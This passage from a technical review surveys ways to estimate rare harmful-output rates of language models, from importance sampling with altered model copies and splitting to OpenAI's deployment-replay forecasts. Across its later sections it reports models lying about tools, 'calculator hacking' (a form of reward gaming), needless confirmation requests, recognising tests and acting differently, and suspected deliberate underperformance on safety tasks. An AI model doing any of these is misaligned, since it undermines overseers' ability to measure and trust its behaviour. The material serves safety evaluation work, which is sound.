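Wang and colleagues also prove that a limit on overestimates, like the one from Markov's inequality, still holds if the tester stops the simulation early. The proof assumes that the estimated share surviving each level is not too high on average. As before, underestimates have no such limit.

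### The missing probabilities of real prompts

A tester who writes the proposal distribution can calculate s(x), the denominator of the importance weight. But if the target distribution is what users will type, nobody knows the numerator, t(x). Even a log of a billion prompts isn't enough to estimate it, because most long prompts appear in the log only once, and a tester can't tell from one appearance whether a prompt's probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻⁴⁰.

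Subset simulation on prompts would run into the same problem, because it needs the ratio t(x′)/t(x) for every change it proposes.

Wu and Hilton suggest using a generative model as the prompt distribution. For example, a tester could train a language model on real prompts and use its probabilities. These are exact for the prompts the model generates, so importance sampling could give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate on those prompts. As with a traffic model, that rate may differ from the one in actual use. Small errors also compound over a long prompt. If the model makes each token of a 100-token prompt 5% too probable, the whole prompt is about 130 times too probable. The errors are likely to be worst for unusual prompts, which are rare in the training data and may cause many of the failures.

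The other methods each avoid calculating t(x) by making an assumption about the tail, such as independent activations or a straight line through the ten highest scores. ARC points out that its two activation methods need only a sample of prompts, and the same is true of the extreme-value forecasts and of Parulekar and Liu's method. Logged traffic can provide the sample, but it contains no prompts that users have yet to send.

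## Rare failures among a model's possible answers to one prompt

A tester who tests only one prompt does not need to know how probable that prompt is. The target distribution is then the language model's own distribution over answers, and the model calculates the probability of every token it might write next. These probabilities are exact, unlike those of a traffic model. But the resulting failure rate, q(x), applies only to the prompt x.

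A model can usually answer a prompt safely and still give a harmful answer on rare occasions. Angell and colleagues gave five openly available chat models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked its most probable next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when it sampled 10,000 answers per request. For Olmo-3-7B, which had the lowest rates of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 samples per request.

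### The weight of an answer

Suppose a proposal model writes the answers in place of the original. For an answer with the tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T, the importance weight is

w(y) = ∏ t(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) / s(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

with one factor per token. Here t and s are the probabilities that the original and the proposal give to a token after the same prompt and the same earlier tokens. The tester runs each finished answer through the original to get its probabilities, multiplies the ratios, and averages wF over all answers as before. The original's probabilities have to include the sampling settings used in deployment, such as the temperature, because these change how often unlikely tokens come up.

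Suppose a model starts 1 in 1,000 of its answers to a harmful request with a word of agreement, and 40% of those answers are harmful. All its other answers are refusals, so the failure rate is 4 in 10,000. If the proposal starts with agreement half the time and otherwise matches the model, each answer that starts with agreement has a weight of 0.002, the same as the hard scenes in the earlier example. With 1,000 samples from this proposal, the relative error is about 6%. The same precision would take about 625,000 samples with plain Monte Carlo.

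Language models give almost every token some probability, so the support condition usually holds, but coverage is harder to achieve. For example, if the original model sometimes starts with a refusal and then complies anyway, this proposal makes such answers rarer instead of more common.

### An altered copy of the model

Angell and colleagues use a copy of the original model as the proposal and shift its activations in a direction that makes failures more common. Three settings control how far the copy departs from the original: the size of the shift, the share of the original mixed in at each token, and the number of tokens after which the original takes over. After that point, every ratio is 1, so a long answer needn't have an extreme weight. The researchers choose the settings with the cross-entropy criterion on 10% of the requests, then use them for every request.

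With 1,000 weighted samples per request, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 plain samples. The researchers report that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo, and that about 500 were enough for rates near 1 in 10,000. They also tested two milder failures, flattering the user and making things up, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. The weighted estimates were at least as accurate as the plain ones at every sample size, with a larger advantage for rarer failures.

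The check is least reliable at the lowest failure rates. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a reference sample of 10,000 answers contains one failure on average, so the reference estimate has a relative error of about 100%. The comparison also leaves out requests whose reference sample contained no failures. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, this would exclude about 90% of requests, and the reference estimates for the rest would be at least ten times too high.

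Small changes in wording had large effects on the failure rate. Another language model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure rate was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful of the 25 rewordings. If users chose among these 26 wordings equally often, the request would produce a harmful answer more than 1% of the time, even if the other 25 wordings never did.

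Direct sampling confirmed the high rates but can't confirm the low ones, such as an estimate of 5 in a trillion for another model, Phi-4. A thousand weighted samples can produce an estimate that small simply because the proposal missed the most probable kinds of failure.

Angell and colleagues then used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest rate among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request ended up in both groups. Predicting the highest rate for new requests would be harder.

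### Training a proposal for one event

To choose the settings for an altered copy, the tester needs a pilot sample that contains some failures. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, even a strongly altered model may produce none. Yang and colleagues therefore train the copy towards the event without any examples of it. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, works as follows:

1. Sample 128 answers from the current copy, which starts out identical to the original.
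2. Score each answer with a surrogate, a smooth quantity that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. If the event is that a certain word appears, the surrogate is the average log probability of that word over all positions.
3. Subtract a penalty for how far the copy's token probabilities have moved from the original's, added up over the whole answer.
4. Adjust the copy's parameters to increase the result.
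5. Strengthen the penalty if the importance weights in the batch are too unequal, and weaken it if they are more equal than necessary.
6. After 300 rounds, freeze the copy and draw a new sample for the weighted estimate.

The surrogate doesn't have to match the event exactly. If the event is that an AI agent gains permissions it shouldn't have and then deletes data, the surrogate could reward the delete command alone. The copy would then waste some samples on delete commands issued without the permissions, but these count as non-failures and don't bias the estimate. A surrogate that doesn't reward one way of failing is worse, because training then makes the copy less likely to produce those failures.

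Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most of these events, a particular token appears somewhere in an answer of 10 to 50 tokens. These events are harmless, but their probabilities can be calculated precisely. At every position in an ordinary answer, the original model assigns a probability to the target coming next. The expected sum of these probabilities, up to the target's first appearance, is exactly the probability of the event, so it can be estimated even if the target never appears in any sampled answer. For the rarest events, with probabilities near one in a billion, the reference values have relative errors of about 1%. No other reference values for language model answers are nearly this precise at such low rates.

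In tests on GPT-2 Small with 50-token answers and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, it took about 1,100 samples to get 95% of repeated estimates within a factor of ten of the truth. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 92 million. These counts exclude the 38,400 answers used in training for each event. The reduction is 84,000-fold in samples but about 950-fold in total computing time.

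For more common events, training can use more compute than it saves. The table gives results for five events in which three words appear in a fixed order in a 10-token answer, again for estimates within a factor of ten.

| Probability per million | Plain samples | Weighted samples | Saving in samples | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,590 | 1,156 | 96 | 12-fold | none (59 times slower) |
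| 103 | 28,999 | 256 | 113-fold | none (2.4 times slower) |
| 30 | 99,215 | 256 | 388-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 5.8 | 521,040 | 512 | 1,020-fold | 7.6-fold |
| 1.3 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090-fold | 35-fold |

Training a separate proposal for each prompt takes less compute than counting failures only when the failures are rarer than about 1 in 30,000. Angell and colleagues worked at rates near 1 in 10,000, where counting would therefore take less compute.

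The events that made this check possible are also the easiest for the method. For a word, the surrogate directly targets the event, and a tester could calculate the word's probability without importance sampling. For something like sabotage, the probability can't be calculated that way, the surrogate is a guess, and nobody has a reference value for a rate of one in a billion.

### Sampling only from the original model

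Liu and colleagues avoid a second model altogether. Their method, Weighted Ensemble, is a form of splitting that copies promising partial answers:

1. Start N answers, each with weight 1/N, and let the original model write a few tokens of each.
2. Sort the partial answers into groups that seem about equally likely to end in failure.
3. Give each group about the same number of places in the next population.
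4. Fill a group's places by drawing from its members, with probability proportional to their weights, and divide the group's total weight equally among the places.
5. Repeat until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of those that fail.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 partial answers look risky and the other 980 look harmless. After step 4, each group has 500 places, and each risky answer has a weight of 0.00004 and each harmless one 0.00196. If 5% of the risky answers end in failure, the tester sees about 25 failures, compared with about one without the copying. The weights of those 25 failures add up to an estimated failure rate of 0.001.

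Copying leaves the total weight of each partial answer unchanged on average, as in splitting with fixed thresholds. The estimate is therefore unbiased however the tester forms the groups, though poor groups increase its variance. Liu and colleagues group partial answers by the model's internal activations early in an answer, because it is hard to tell from the first few words whether a text will turn out harmful. Later they switch to the grader's score for the partial text.

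Liu and colleagues' splitting method improved only modestly on plain Monte Carlo. In one experiment, a model with 33 million parameters continued a children's story, and the failure was a toxic continuation, which had a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. With 14,336 samples, plain Monte Carlo finds no failures in about 84% of runs, while the best version of splitting found none in only 3%. But splitting's typical error in a single run was still about 160% of the true rate, compared with 237% for plain Monte Carlo, so it needed about half as many samples for the same accuracy. A version that grouped by the grader's score throughout needed more than twice as many samples as plain Monte Carlo.

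On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, they report smaller errors than two methods with separate proposals, including Angell and colleagues'. But on requests about disinformation, the altered model in this comparison gave harmful answers in 2.3% of samples, compared with 2.6% for the original. A proposal that doesn't make failures more common can't help, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a well-tuned one would perform.

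Splitting has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which made failures about six times as common, then recalculated the estimates from the old samples. The two methods with separate proposals gave estimates about 60% too low, because proposals aimed at failures under the old threshold rarely produce the milder answers that the new threshold includes. The splitting estimates that used internal activations were within about 2% of the reference value.

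Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also have the original write all the text, but they use a Markov chain over whole answers. At each step, the method cuts the current answer at some token, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. The acceptance rule makes answers appear in proportion to

t(y) · e^(−λφ(y))

where φ is a score for the answer and λ controls how strongly the chain favours extreme scores. Dorman and colleagues run chains with several values of λ and combine them into one weighted estimate. The original's probability t(y) cancels from the weights, and the method estimates the unknown normalising constants from the samples. The tester needs only text from the model, provided that the model can be made to continue a partial answer.

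The researchers applied this method to a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, and estimated how often a story is very hard to read. Using about 400 million tokens, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower with the chains than with plain sampling. The estimates are consistent but biased, because a chain takes time to reach its intended distribution. When the researchers compared full chains with half-length ones, some of the lowest estimates changed by nearly 100%, so they trust these only to the order of magnitude.

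Plain sampling couldn't provide reference values for events that rare. Yang and colleagues later tried it on their token events, with slightly more computing time than their own method used. It was accurate for moderately common events but never produced an event with a probability below about 1 in 100,000.

### Extrapolating from a model that fails more often

A tester can also measure the failure rate of less safe versions of a model and extrapolate to the original. Pernice and Aranguri did this in May 2026 with Qwen 3 4B and a modified version that rarely refuses. They mixed the two models' logits, with a share α from the original, so α = 1 is the original model. In their tests, once the rate of harmful answers was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as α rose. For example, if the rate were 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.6, the line would reach one in a million at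 α = 1.

They report that the method needs up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling, but that figure is for sorting prompts, not measuring rates. They took harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row and asked which of them it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did with 30 times as many answers. It also did better than importance sampling, but the importance sampling used the modified model as its proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

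ALE, the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, needs no specially made unsafe model. It uses two versions of the same model, M from before a round of safety fine-tuning and N from after it, and defines a family of models by

ln p_α(u) = ln M(u) + α[ln M(u) − ln N(u)] − ln Z_α

for each possible next token u, where Z_α makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives N and setting it to 0 gives M. Positive values go beyond M and exaggerate whatever the fine-tuning suppressed.

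The method first decides where to measure. It samples answers at many values of α and calculates how far each model has moved from M, which doesn't require grading them. From this it works out the rough shape of the failure curve and picks a value α* just before the curve starts to level off. The tester then grades about 1,000 answers from that model and calculates the share that fail, P*. The slope of the curve comes from the same failures:

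slope of ln P = average over failures of d ln p_α(y)/dα

This holds because P is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers. Each term on the right follows from token probabilities that the computer has already calculated. The estimate for another value of α is

ln P̂(α) = ln P* + (α − α*) · slope

In the example of code that compares secret tokens, α* was 4.5 and 124 of 1,024 answers (12%) failed. If the slope were 1.6, the estimate for the fine-tuned model at α = −1 would be 0.12 · e^(−5.5 × 1.6), or about 2 in 100,000. An error of 0.1 in the slope would change the result by a factor of 1.7. The line may also bend between the two points, and the measurement at α* can't rule that out.

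The same graded answers also give an ordinary weighted estimate, which doesn't assume a straight line but needs good coverage. Reichherzer and colleagues report the extrapolation as their result and use the weighted estimate as a check.

### Where weighting missed the failures

Their experiments compare both kinds of estimate with direct counts for 41 failure rates, the lowest a few in 100,000. All the models were versions of Qwen3-8B that wrote short pieces of code. The extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 of the 41 cases. The study included only rates with at least five directly counted failures, and a count as low as five has a relative error of up to 45%.

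In 29 cases, the model completed a single expression, and failures mostly took one form. In these cases, a weighted estimate with a carefully chosen proposal was typically off by a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for the extrapolation, but the weighted estimate needed about four times as many graded answers.

In the other 12 cases, the model wrote the body of a function, code that can fail in several ways. For each case, Reichherzer and colleagues checked what share of the directly counted failures were programs that also appeared among the exaggerated model's failures. The table shows eight of the 12 cases. An estimate of 1 matches the direct count exactly.

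| Direct rate per 10,000 | Failures counted | Share reproduced | Extrapolated estimate | Weighted, same answers | Weighted, tuned proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 21 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 11 | 23 | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 |
| 39 | 20 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
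| 1.9 | 29 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| 81 | 83 | 100% | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The weighted estimates were usually better than the extrapolation when the exaggerated model reproduced most of the failures, but they could be far off when it reproduced few or none. In the worst case, both weighted estimates were below 2% of the direct count, and nothing in the sample indicated the error. The 95% interval for the estimate of 0.013 ran from 0.008 to 0.02.

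One task, converting a configuration file, suggests how this happens. Fine-tuning taught the model to load the file with a safe function. In the direct counts for two of the fine-tuned versions, every failure used the safe function but didn't handle one of its errors. Exaggerating the difference between M and N undoes the fine-tuning, so it presumably brought back mostly the unsafe function, which these versions had stopped using. Any proposal that reverses safety training could have this problem, because the failures left after training may differ from those it removed.

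The extrapolation did better than weighting in these cases, but the reason is unclear, since it used the same failures. In the worst case for weighting, the weights imply that the kinds of failure in the sample make up about 1.3% of the true rate. A straight line through those failures gave an estimate of 131% of the true rate. If the weights are right, the line was about a hundred times too high for the failures it was based on, and it matched the total only because other kinds of failure made up the difference, which may be luck. Of the three cases in which the exaggerated model reproduced the fewest failures, the extrapolation was close in two and too low by a factor of eight in the third.

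A tester can't use the share of reproduced failures as a warning, because calculating it requires the direct count that the method is supposed to replace. A large gap between the extrapolated and weighted estimates is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show which is wrong.

Another experiment shows how much a weighted estimate can depend on one answer. Reichherzer and colleagues increased α in steps, moving the proposal further from the original. The typical error hardly changed over the first three units of α, but at the third, one estimate was 283 times too low. One unit earlier, a single answer had supplied 99.1% of that estimate, and that answer did not appear in the new sample.

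### What each method needs

The methods differ in how much access to the model they require and in how well anyone has checked them.

| Method | Writes the answers | Access needed | Unbiased | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Altered copy | Model parameters | Yes | 10,000 plain answers per prompt |
| Yang and colleagues | Trained copy | Model parameters and a surrogate | Yes | Calculated probabilities down to about 1 in a billion |
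| Liu and colleagues | Original | Partial answers, and activations for the best results | Yes | About 1 million plain stories, or 10,000 plain answers to each harmful request |
| Dorman and colleagues | Original, steered by a Markov chain | Text only | No, but consistent | 4.2 million plain answers, too few for the far tail |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Mixtures with a less safe version | Token probabilities of both models | No | Whether a prompt fails at all in 100,000 answers |
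| Reichherzer and colleagues | Exaggerated version | Token probabilities before and after fine-tuning | No, but the weighted check is | Direct counts of at least five failures |

A developer has all of this access to its own models. An outside tester who can only send prompts to a commercial model can use only Dorman and colleagues' method or splitting by the grader's score, and both work only if the model can continue partial answers.

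All the evidence comes from small open models (8 million to 14 billion parameters) answering a single prompt. Several studies capped answers at 48 to 160 tokens. Angell and colleagues left out models that reason before they answer, and Reichherzer and colleagues switched off reasoning in the model they used. For a reasoning model, the weight must include a ratio for every token of the reasoning, even if the grader is given only the final answer, so long reasoning can make the weights extremely unequal.

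### From one answer to a conversation

Angell and colleagues propose a formula for conversations but haven't tested it. Let xₖ be the user's message in turn k and yₖ the model's answer. The weight of a conversation with K turns is

w = ∏ₖ t(yₖ | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ) / s(yₖ | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ)

where the ratio for each answer is itself a product over its tokens. The user's messages don't appear in the weight as separate factors, because their probabilities are the same whichever model writes the answers. The grader judges the whole conversation, and the estimate is the average of wF over many conversations.

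To use the formula, a tester needs realistic first messages and a simulator that responds to each answer as a real user would. The estimate is unbiased only for the simulated users. The simulator must also react realistically to harmful or strange answers that the original model almost never gives, and logs of real conversations contain few examples of such answers.

Long conversations also make the weights more unequal, as long simulations do. Twenty answers of 50 tokens already involve 1,000 ratios.

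A tester can extrapolate without the product of ratios by measuring the share of conversations that fail at several mixtures of the two models. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying their method to entire multi-turn tests this way, but so far they have shown the straight-line trend only for single answers.

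## Forecasting misbehaviour by replaying deployment traffic

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecast how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave, then checked the forecasts against the model's traffic after release. The researchers drew their prompts from logs of real conversations, so they didn't need to know how probable any prompt was. Nobody has published an equivalent comparison of a self-driving car's predicted crash rate with the same car's later record on public roads.

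### How a replay works

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest. What remains is the prefix.
2. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next response to each prefix.
3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any important ones to the list.
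4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of responses it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the rates.

If D is the distribution of prefixes in the logs and q(h) is the chance that the candidate misbehaves after prefix h, the forecast estimates

E[q(h)], with h drawn from D

This method is plain Monte Carlo, with logged traffic used in place of the target distribution. Every prefix counts equally, so importance weights can't introduce error. The forecast is unbiased for the misbehaviour rate on logged prefixes in the replay environment. It predicts the rate after release well only if people use the new model much as they used the old one and the model behaves in the replay as it does in ChatGPT.

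The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine concern deception, such as inventing a tool's output. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the responses.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts.

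### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The table shows eight of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in flagged responses per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
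| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the last category, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low. Chance can't explain the gap, because a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three flagged responses among the roughly 200,000 replayed, while the real rate would have produced about 70.

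Replays were better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared them with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. That test covers only nine content categories. Across the three releases, 13 of the rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays got the direction right for 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts for 7.

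The gap is less decisive than it looks. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties in the extremism category, where the test produced no unsafe answers from any model. Without extremism, the replays got 9 of 10 cases right and Challenging Prompts got 7. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blinded forecasts for GPT-5.4, of which the replays got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two. The replays' correct extremism forecast for GPT-5.4 also rested on very few responses, since a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 corresponds to about one flagged response in one replay and two in the other.

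Over all 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

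The study's formal test gave a similar result. It scored a forecast p against the observed share k of flagged responses by

−[ k ln p + (1 − k) ln(1 − p) ]

where lower is better. The replays scored better than the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66, so the difference could easily be chance). This score gives more weight to common kinds of misbehaviour. Relative to the old rates, the replays lost more on fabricated facts, where they were off by a factor of 2.5, than on calculator hacking, where they were off by 21. Their large gain on lying about tools almost cancelled the loss on fabricated facts. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have been nearly level.

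The replays forecast rates more accurately than the estimates from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes.

They put more emphasis on the 11 categories in which GPT-5.4's rate differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays came closer than the old rates in eight of these. But choosing categories by how much they changed puts the old rates at a disadvantage, because it selects only categories where the old rate is off by at least that factor. Before release, a developer knows only which changes the replay predicts. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and only four of those were closer to the outcome than the old rate. The other four were further away.

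### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the new model's users send different prompts, or because the replay environment differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues later replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own traffic. The total error is the product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (replay on own prefixes / real rate) × (replay on old prefixes / replay on own prefixes)

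The first ratio on the right measures the effect of the environment, because the model and the source of the prefixes are the same in its numerator and denominator. The second ratio measures the effect of the shift in prompts, because only the prefixes differ. The two errors can partly cancel.

The environment mattered more in the largest errors. With a perfect replay environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replays ran the model with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. If they are right, later forecasts should have fewer large errors, but the study doesn't test this on a new release.

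A developer can look for such errors before release by replaying the current model on its own traffic. For harassment, the replay of GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 per 100,000 against a real rate of about 56, and the replay of GPT-5.4 gave 36.5 against a real rate of 63.4. Because both replays were too low by a third or more, comparing GPT-5.4's replay with GPT-5.2's real rate wrongly suggested a large fall. Comparing the two replays suggests almost no change, which is closer to the actual rise. The study's predictions of direction all compare two replays, so errors shared by both models tend to cancel, as they do when two versions of a driving system are tested in the same simulator.

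Calculator hacking is also the study's best evidence that replays can reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of replayed traffic would have found it before release. This is only one success, identified in retrospect, and the behaviour was fairly common. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new. In a sample that large, a behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 responses would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit catches anything that appears at least ten times, and that there are at most ten unknown kinds of misbehaviour. Under those assumptions, they had at most a 5% chance of missing a new behaviour that common.

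### Why recognisable tests bias a failure rate

Replays have another advantage over invented tests, which is that they look like ordinary use. Language models can often tell when they are in a test, and they may then behave differently. Let d(x) be the chance that the model recognises situation x as a test, a(x) its chance of failing if it does, and b(x) its chance of failing if it doesn't. However the tester samples and weights the situations, the estimate converges on

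E[ d(x)·a(x) + (1 − d(x))·b(x) ]

with x drawn from the target distribution. If the model treats real use as real, the true failure rate is E[b(x)]. Importance weights correct how often each situation counts, but they can't turn a(x) into b(x).

For example, suppose a model fails once in 1,000 real conversations but only once in 10,000 when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, the estimate settles at about 1.1 in 10,000, a ninth of the true rate. The support condition fails here. If the signs of a test count as part of the situation, real situations lack those signs, and the test hardly ever samples situations without them.

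Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 recognises different kinds of test. They showed each finished conversation to a separate copy of the model and asked whether the conversation came from real use or a test. Monitors also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any discussion of how someone might be checking or scoring it.

| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
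|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

Scheming here means covertly working against what the developer or user wants, and reward hacking means gaming a task's scoring. The copy of GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`.

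The 26.80% for scheming comes almost entirely from one test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which supplied roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 runs. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, the model's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test, although the copy could identify nearly all of those runs as tests when asked. A model that can recognise a test may not think about whether it is in one, or may not write the thought down.

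Replays were no more recognisable as tests than real traffic on any of the three measures, and even scored slightly lower. In the online discussion *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant attributed this to tool errors and other unexpected events, which can make real use look like a test too. The result is encouraging, but it comes from replaying GPT-5.2 on its own conversations. A newer model might detect that a different model wrote the answers in the prefix.

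### Whether awareness changes behaviour

OpenAI researchers have written that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The replay study's results support this. A monitor rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much reasoning about oversight affected the model's decisions. The ratings averaged 50.5 in the scheming tests and 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests, but only 0.05 in replays. However, these ratings are one model's interpretation of another's reasoning, and they don't show what the tested model would have done if it had been unaware of being tested.

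An experiment from November 2026 suggests that the effect depends on what the model thinks the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied AI agents on long tasks in which they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models made the right choice less often in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it what the test was supposedly measuring had a large effect, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting the rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning.

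The models behaved worse in these tests than in real use, so the measured failure rates would be too high. People usually worry about the opposite, that models behave better in tests, which would make the rates too low. A tester therefore can't treat a rate from a recognisable test as either an upper or a lower limit on the real one. Correcting for the bias would require estimating how much the model's behaviour differs between tests and real use, based on real traffic or something very close to it.

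Some concerns about deliberate deception remain even with replays. The news site Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, the replay study's lead author, is "very worried" that GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforms on some safety-related tasks. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that it would probably be unable to catch a model doing this covertly. If a model deliberately underperforms in real use, a replay may reproduce the behaviour, but the forecast will include it only if the grader recognises it. Many of the graders rely on the model's written reasoning to identify its intentions.

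### Simulated tools for coding agents

Regenerating a chat response requires only the text of the conversation, but a coding agent also reads files, runs programs and sends requests over a network, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. The files and services may have changed since the original run, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast.

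Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulating model the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a searchable database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

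They then showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The model mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about chance. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own Codex traffic also produced misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the match as "just about, within error bars".

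That is good evidence that the simulated tools work when the model and the tasks stay the same, but weaker evidence that they work for a new model. The record of the original run helps less when the new model takes different actions, which is also when it is most likely to do something its predecessor never did. The model that tried to spot the simulations was also a version of GPT-5.4, and a more capable model might notice differences that it missed. The study gives forecasts for GPT-5.5, which misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but it doesn't compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's traffic after release.

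OpenAI has since used this kind of replay for Astra. In the replay of 54,218 Codex tasks described earlier, Astra received roughly half as many higher-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate of 0.063% corresponds to about 34 flags, so Sol must have had about 70. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

### A public substitute for private logs

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. On average, the estimated rates were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT traffic.

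These averages appear to be geometric means, which give less weight to large misses than ordinary means do. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a geometric mean error of 1.75 for the replays of ChatGPT traffic, but an ordinary mean of 2.6, because of the large miss on calculator hacking. Replays of WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate in 63.9% of comparisons, only a little better than chance.

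Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. 95% of their estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were much larger in six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting, so such failures have few chances to occur.

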